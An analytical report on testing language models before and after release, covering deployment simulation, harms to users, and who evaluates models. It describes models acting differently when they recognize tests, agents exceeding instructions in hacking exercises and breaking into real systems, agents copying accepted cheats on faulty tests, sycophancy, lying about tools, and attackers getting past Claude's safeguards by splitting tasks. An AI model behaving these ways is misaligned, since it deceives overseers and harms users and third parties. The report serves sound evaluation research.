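Conditions vary while a model is in service, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides some evidence of how much. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI changed its system instructions during these periods, so users probably did not cause all of the variation.

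Long relationships with a chatbot are difficult to test before release because they take so long to develop. Weidinger and colleagues think some risks of these relationships will evolve in unexpected ways, and they call for longer studies than researchers had published by 2025. A tester can simulate a lonely user for an afternoon, but a real user's attachment after a year also depends on what else happened in that year. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had taken account of interaction between people and AI.

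When agents work with other agents, the possible combinations soon outnumber any list of tests. A thousand different agents form about 500,000 pairs, and many tasks involve larger groups. Vadlamani and colleagues add that a failure may come from how parts of a system fit together, in which case testing each model separately would miss it.

Testers can try any of these conditions before release, and developers already try some. But they have to guess which will become common, and users may prove them wrong within weeks.

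### Models that recognize tests

Alignment tests are meant to show whether a model acts as its developers intend. Their results are less trustworthy if the model can tell it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests.

Apollo Research encountered this problem with GPT-5 in 2025. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and in 48% it considered how someone would grade the task. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* concludes that the model might behave better in these tests than in deployment. When Apollo tested Astra a year later, it found signs of awareness in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. These percentages include only what a model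 writes down, so they may understate the problem. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers made the opposite mistake, describing parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their instructions. Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were simulated, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of real danger. But a model that is careless whenever it suspects a test may also be careless with real systems that it mistakes for simulated ones.

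### Simulating a release in advance

A developer could reply that more realistic simulation would reveal much of this before release. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with a method it calls deployment simulation (originally production evaluations). The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. AI graders count the misbehavior in these replies, and OpenAI uses the resulting rate to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

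Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The table gives six of their 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

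| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, especially the one that lying about tools would triple. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its releases. In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7.

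The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. These categories matter most, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which they will be.

The forecasting errors were serious. At 100 million replies a day, the forecast rate of calculator hacking implies 1,700 cases a day, while the actual rate implies 35,200. Emotional reliance was three times as common as predicted. The method produces only one new reply per conversation, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, so the missing relationship between user and model may not explain the errors.

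Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real service's environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is the best evidence for the developer's reply, since engineers can fix such differences, and OpenAI has since addressed the one it suspects most. However, the team revised its March forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so the published forecasts were not strictly made before release.

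For ordinary chat, simulation also greatly reduces the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 99% of traditional tests.

The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Unknown kinds of failure are even harder to detect, because an auditor has to notice a pattern that nobody has described. In a sample of about 700,000, Williams and colleagues expected to catch new kinds of misalignment only at rates above roughly 0.003%, and only if their audit found every kind that appeared at least ten times. For a known failure that never appeared in the sample,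 the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate about seven times lower.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the simulation has to imitate the files and services they use. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used another model to imitate the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for seriously misaligned behavior, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none of Astra's runs at the highest level of severity. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one highest-severity case in 18,000 tasks.

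Test recognition was also a bigger problem here. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because the original traffic came from several models. It also notes that the gap between Astra and Sol persisted in tasks where neither model showed awareness.

Deployment simulation lets developers learn about a model before its release, but it still depends on earlier releases. OpenAI needed people's conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, and it needed GPT-5.4's real users to discover that the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong. A new kind of product has no earlier conversations to replay, and a much more capable model may attract uses that its predecessor's users never tried.

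Public conversations, which outsiders can use without access to private records, have the same limitation. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Most of the resulting estimates were close enough to be useful, but the errors for the six categories most connected to agents were about 37 times larger than for the rest, probably because few people used chatbots as agents then.

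Weidinger and colleagues recommend using what evaluators learn after release to improve testing before release, as regulators have done with medical devices. Reports in a US incident database revealed device failures linked to patients' race, and these findings informed new guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in trials before sale. An AI developer might learn from monitoring that users often misunderstand a model's code even when it runs correctly, and begin testing whether the next model's code is easy to read.

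## Which further risks a post-release review could cover

Reviewers of a released model could study harm to individual users, damage to people's judgment and learning, discrimination, loss of privacy, political manipulation, effects on work, and failures that spread among AI agents. They could also reassess the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control, using evidence of what people have done with the model.

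*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI models by how directly they come from the model. A first-order effect is the output itself, such as a biased answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the model, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) measure first-order effects but leave out what people do with the answers.

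The evidence for these harms varies a lot in strength. Lawsuits contain allegations, and the finding that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier is only a correlation. Randomized trials can show cause, but for ethical reasons they usually measure milder outcomes than the harms that worry people most.

### Harm to individual users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

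OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead. None of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI thinks contributed to the sycophancy. The user trial counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

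OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. Its account is good evidence of what the model did and what the tests missed, but it doesn't establish how many people acted on bad advice or were worse off for it.

Six months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time.

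| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure how common distress is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates are also fragile. Suppose a detector finds all 7 people with signs of psychosis among 10,000 users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 17 people, 10 of them by mistake.

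The stronger claim is that chatbots cause delusions and suicides. Seven lawsuits against OpenAI made allegations of this kind in November 2025, and 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards the next month. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, using a language model to label the messages for 28 features. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

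Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so their logs can't show how common these spirals are. The logs also can't prove that the chatbots caused the spirals. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were more frequent in long conversations, but they could be a cause or a result of the length.

The logs did make a better test possible. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users to newer models. As in OpenAI's deployment simulation, the models wrote only the next reply, which another model graded for 16 harmful or protective behaviors. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. The original chatbots had done so in 86%, but the researchers had picked those passages because they were harmful, so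 even the same model would probably score better on a second try.

The rate of failing to discourage self-harm also rose with conversation length, from 30.0% to 41.1% when the replay included 350 earlier messages. A developer that tests only short conversations will therefore underestimate the danger. Anyone can download the short version of the test, but the researchers did not release the long one because they could not reliably remove personal details from so much text.

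There is experimental evidence that a model's behaviour can cause emotional dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of an open-weight model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, and their sense that the AI understood them by 10.

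Meanwhile, the warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's mental or social health. The trial shows that a model's manner can make people more attached to it, but not that the attachment made them ill.

Other results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that link heavy use to more loneliness and others that found chatbots reduced it. A reviewer who wants to protect users would probably learn more by finding out which users and designs have bad outcomes than by asking whether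 companions are harmful on average.

### Judgment and learning

Sycophancy can affect people who are not in distress. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

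The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that took their side less readily. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. The experiment shows that sycophancy caused these differences, though it recorded only what people said just after the conversation, not what they later did. The results also suggest that users' approval of the GPT-4o update was a predictable mistake.

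Anthropic has looked for similar problems in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs or to let the model make their moral judgments or personal decisions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so researchers did not have to read private chats.

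The most common severe problem was distortion of a user's beliefs, such as confirming that someone is the target of a conspiracy. It appeared in roughly 1,100 conversations (0.076%). A pre-release test with 1,000 similar conversations would contain fewer than one such case on average. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

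The potential for harm is easier to observe than harm itself. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI drafted and regretting it. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish what caused these outcomes. Moderate and severe problems also seemed to become more common during 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but the researchers can't tell whether the models or the people giving ratings had changed.

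Education is better suited to experiments because schools already measure learning. In fall 2025, the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

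This result is puzzling, even though random assignment usually settles what caused a difference. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. A conference version of the study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, with weaker statistical support. If access didn't affect nonusers, users must have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Perhaps having the tutor changed how instructors taught or graded. With only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance.

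Most instructors had left the tutor in its default mode, which gives answers directly. By contrast, a tutor in *One Click Away* that coached Tennessee middle schoolers instead of giving answers raised their math scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams. The tutor's design may matter more than the model behind it, but these trials also differ in their students, subjects and measures of learning.

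### Cheating that spreads among agents

A team of agents can misbehave in ways its members rarely would alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade, but it could instead report the fault. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

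Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating substantially, but much less once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

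Vaid changed one thing at a time, so the experiments show cause. How often this happens in real companies is unknown. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

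A developer could run these experiments before release, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work. Evaluators would still need evidence from use to learn how customers set up their teams of agents. In one experiment, telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Many customers may write something similar without expecting harm.

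### Discrimination, privacy, politics and work

Evaluators can test for some discrimination without studying users. They might send a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare its recommendations. This works before or after release, but it doesn't measure the effect of instructions an employer adds or whether recruiters follow the model's advice.

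It would also miss harm from a model that treats everyone alike. At Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students. The doubts about the main result apply here too, and Liu and colleagues found little evidence of other differences between groups. But if the gap is real, only a study of actual students could have revealed it.

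On privacy, Kirk and colleagues found that people felt comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the study's model. Their comfort averaged 68 on a 100-point scale and was slightly higher with the warmer versions. Whether sharing this information hurts anyone depends on what the company keeps and who can see it, so reviewers would need to examine the company's records and contracts as well as the model.

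A post-release review could cover political slant, which can appear suddenly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization. Testing before release could not have caught this change, because it was made later. The episode is evidence of Grok's output, but much weaker evidence that the output changed people's opinions.

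Effects on work are the hardest to attribute to a model. An employer who stops hiring junior staff may be responding to several AI products at once, or to a weak economy. Schwartz and colleagues assign such questions to program evaluation, the methods used to judge public policies. A review of one model can still help by reporting which tasks people give it. For example, Vaid cites a finding that 37.2% of conversations with one popular assistant concerned computer and mathematical occupations. Labor economists can use that figure to decide which occupations to study, but they can't determine from it whether anyone lost a job.

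### Catastrophic risks in actual use

After release, reviewers can check whether their earlier judgment about catastrophic risks was right. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing a client's defenses.

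A capability test can measure whether a model can hack. The incident also showed how real attackers deceive a model, and that Claude was unreliable help to them because it sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not check its estimate of how much of the work the AI did.

Experience after release is less informative about the risk of biological weapons. A year without an attack could mean that safeguards work, that models add little to what attackers can already do, or that nobody capable has tried. Reviewers can learn more from attempts that don't lead to an attack, such as a user rewording a request about a pathogen until the model answers.

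### A test for what belongs in scope

No reviewer can study all of this. Four questions help to choose.

1. Could someone have found the problem before release?
2. Is it severe or widespread?
3. Can evaluators trace it to the model?
4. Can anyone act on the finding?

The GPT-4o update and the Maryland tutor are useful to compare because both involve the same family of model. OpenAI could have found the sycophancy before release, since its expert testers partly noticed it and the Reddit test by Cheng and colleagues would work on an unreleased model. But OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy, and the problem became obvious only in real use. The update reached very many people. OpenAI could trace the problem because it began with one update, and could respond by restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sycophancy clearly belonged in a post-release review in April 2025. Now that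 developers know about sycophancy, they should test for it before release too, and later reviews can check whether those tests work.

The answers to the first two questions also favour including the tutor. Nobody could have measured a semester's grades before release, and a fall of 0.37 standard deviations would be serious if confirmed. But the result is hard to attribute to GPT-4o because so few students used the tutor and most instructors chose the setting that gives students the answers. The university can change that setting or drop the tutor, but OpenAI could do little with the finding. The trial was well worth running as a product study, but it is a poor candidate for a review of a frontier model.

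The first question is about timing, so a "yes" means testing for the risk before release as well as in later checks. A "no" to the third often means that somebody else should investigate. Reviewers may not be able to answer the second and third questions, on severity and cause, until they have studied the harm. So it makes sense to look briefly at any plausible complaint, and to require good answers to all four questions only before starting an expensive study.

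### Objections to a broad scope

Reviewers could pay less attention to catastrophic risks if they also cover every other kind. Few people can judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a developer's safety staff can investigate only a limited number of reports at once. If they receive a hundred complaints about flattery, they might miss one about an agent that stole a password.

The shortage of specialists is the smaller problem. Many of the people who studied delusions, apologies and grades are psychologists and education researchers, few of whom would otherwise work on pathogens. But the same developer staff handle every kind of risk, so someone has to sort reports by severity. Developers can also learn about rare failures from common ones. GPT-4o apparently became sycophantic because its training rewarded something slightly different from what OpenAI wanted. People who worry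 about losing control of AI fear the same kind of error in more capable models.

Another objection is that a reviewer can present a political judgment as a finding about safety. Sharma and colleagues used a rating scale in which one example of severe distortion is a model telling a user that they are right about a government plot. Most such beliefs are false, but some are true. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human baseline, drawn from Reddit and advice columns, probably reflects American norms. When a review relies heavily on judgments about what is true or decent, its conclusions will depend more on who conducts it.

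If reviewers publish their definitions, critics can rerun the analysis with their own. Reviewers can also favor outcomes that people of any politics would recognize as harm, such as self-injury or lost savings. To measure slant, they can ask a model matched questions about the left and the right and report how differently it answers, without ruling on which answer is correct. Someone still has to choose the questions, which is a good reason to have reviewers who disagree with each other.

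In the United States, the First Amendment limits government power over speech. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their regulatory power to pressure companies into punishing views the officials dislike. The same year, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

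These limits make it risky for the government to review political content, but not most other subjects. A federal evaluator can study whether a chatbot refers suicidal users to a crisis line without taking a position on anyone's opinions. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a university or charity from criticizing a model's politics. The objection therefore supports a broad scope that includes political slant, with reviewers outside government assessing it.

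In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They cited national security and crime as reasons for the change, and did not claim that bias had become less harmful. Opponents of a broad scope can fairly take this as a sign that the wider subjects were always political. But it also suggests that a narrow scope can be just as political, and that governments may stop testing a subject when ministers' priorities change.

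The institute's work stayed broader than the announcement implied. Five of the seven people who ran the trial of relationship-seeking AI, published that December, list the institute as an affiliation. Reviewers who depend on a government may keep some freedom to study ordinary harms, but that freedom is not guaranteed.

Finally, many harms come from a product or from the organization that deploys it. A model's developer does not choose a tutor's settings, an employer's hiring rules or the way a company organizes its agents. Blaming the developer for all of these harms would be unfair, and it could leave the people who made the bad choices with no reason to fix them.

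Evaluators can often tell whether a harm comes from the model or the product by comparing products. If the same harm appears in several products built on one model, and fades when those products switch to another model, the first model is probably the cause. If it appears in one product but not in others that use the same model, the product's maker should be held responsible. Deployers can also run their own studies. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

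## Who could evaluate released models, and what each group sees

The University of Maryland could measure an AI tutor's effect on grades because it had the grades and could decide which instructors got the tutor. The model's developer had neither the grades nor that control, but it could see how the model behaved with millions of other people. Every evaluator has only some of the relevant information, so the choice of evaluator affects which problems are found.

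### Four groups

The evaluators could be developers, government institutes, assessors whom a developer hires or invites, or outside reviewers such as universities, charities, journalists, professional bodies and groups of affected users. The table is a rough judgment of how they compare, and there are many exceptions.

| | Developers | Government institutes | Hired or embedded assessors | Outside reviewers |
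| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Know the model best; know less about medicine or teaching | Strong on weapons and hacking, with some classified knowledge | Strong on the few risks they specialize in | The widest range of fields, but very uneven |
| Access | Everything, including usage data | Often models with safeguards removed | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the public product, plus what users share |
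| Independence | None | From the company, but not from ministers | Partial | From both, but not from funders or their own opinions |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks | Days to months | Days for a journalist, a year or more for a trial |
| Public legitimacy | Low when the result suits the company | Depends on trust in the government | Depends on the terms of the deal | Depends on reputation and openness |

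A developer may hold records that nobody has read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare files for an outsider.

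A second evaluator may explain the same facts differently. UK AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise. This happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI both published analyses in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of improved training or because those models recognized the test. UK AISI had its own decisions to defend, since it had deliberately left internet access on, as it did in all its hacking tests at the time, and a university group with the same transcripts would have been more neutral.

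Outside reviewers often see most directly how a model affects people. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied could tell researchers what had happened in their lives, which no developer could learn from the conversations alone. Pharmacists meet patients who have followed a chatbot's advice, and journalists can interview a victim's family within days. Each of these groups sees only a small and probably unrepresentative part of a model's use.

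### Money, editorial control and continued access

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. The most obvious respect is money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. AVERI, a research institute that audits AI developers, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from the newsletter MINT Research.

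Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluator may publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers can't tell whether the reviewers wrote more gently because Anthropic had a veto.

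An evaluator that needs developers to invite it back has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody pays it or edits its work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Redwood is mostly free of this pressure, because losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. CAISI is more exposed to it, because American developers submit models voluntarily and CAISI's superiors can tell it to stop publishing.

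Readers can take these ties into account if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (2025), which examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, proposes that every report describe who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, what methods and resources they used, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. University researchers would have to disclose free computing they received from a company, and a hired firm would have to disclose its fee.

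### Collecting facts and judging them

Shlegeris divides third-party assessment into generating facts, such as testing whether a model can hack, and analyzing evidence, or working out what the known facts imply about risk. He puts dangerous-capability tests by METR and UK AISI in the first group and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in the second. The two jobs seem to need different skills. He sees little benefit, for example, in having the people who try to break into a company's computers work for the organization that makes the overall assessment.

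Shlegeris expects third parties to generate only a small share of the facts that matter during the period of greatest risk, with companies reporting the rest. This is plausible for dangers inside a developer, where the company holds nearly all the records, but less so for harm to users. OpenAI could not have reported the Maryland grades, however honest it was, because it did not have them. After release, outsiders are needed to supply some of the facts as well as the analysis.

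Sometimes an assessor reads secret evidence and publishes only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and contrasts it with analysis based on facts readers can also see. Secrecy may be necessary to protect trade secrets or information useful to attackers, but readers then have to trust the assessor's judgment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is poorly suited to loss-of-control risk. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If the evidence is public, researchers who disagree about method can each analyze it. Much of the research on ordinary harms is easier to check because existing methods can measure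 outcomes such as a change in exam results.

Analysts also have to decide how to rate a company that withholds evidence. They can give it a poor rating to encourage disclosure, since rating it on their best guess would reward it for hiding bad news. But harsh ratings are easier to dismiss. Shlegeris recalls that the website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that this made the site less credible to some Google DeepMind staff.

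### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scored the detail in each on seven subjects. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

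The gap probably exaggerates the difference between developers and third parties. A developer scored 0 for every subject that its release report left out. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper with nothing on the subject would rarely have been included. The scores also measure detail, and a detailed evaluation can still be wrong. The safer conclusion is that outsiders usually explain their work well when they study a subject, and that developers often publish nothing about it.

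The gaps differ by subject and by company. These are average scores for four large developers' release reports.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
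| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Outsiders fill much of the gap in companies' work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can test using the public model. They can do little to assess data-labeling labor (the last row) without the company's help, because only the company knows whom it employed and on what terms. Only 8% of release reports covered this subject, and third parties published almost nothing on it.

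Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply. The average score across all developers fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when only four models came out, to 0.18 three years later. The researchers also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but that trend is less certain because the score for the last quarter they studied, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023.

The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company employee said that the firm downplays bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only when they help sell a product, affect business results or are required. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the gaps are deliberate.

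Outside reviewers also leave gaps in coverage. They mostly study American models, then Chinese ones, and give little attention to less popular systems. The comparison also leaves out effects on people and society, such as lost learning or emotional dependence, so it can't show who covers those best.

### Whether companies respond

People may not act on a published finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public signs of a response to such findings. It covered 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

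Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 involved significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

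The 86% of serious findings with no recorded response may include some that companies fixed. The study would count a fix as no response if the developer didn't announce it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or didn't credit the evaluator. But an unannounced fix leaves the evaluator unable to check whether it worked, and customers unaware that they were at risk.

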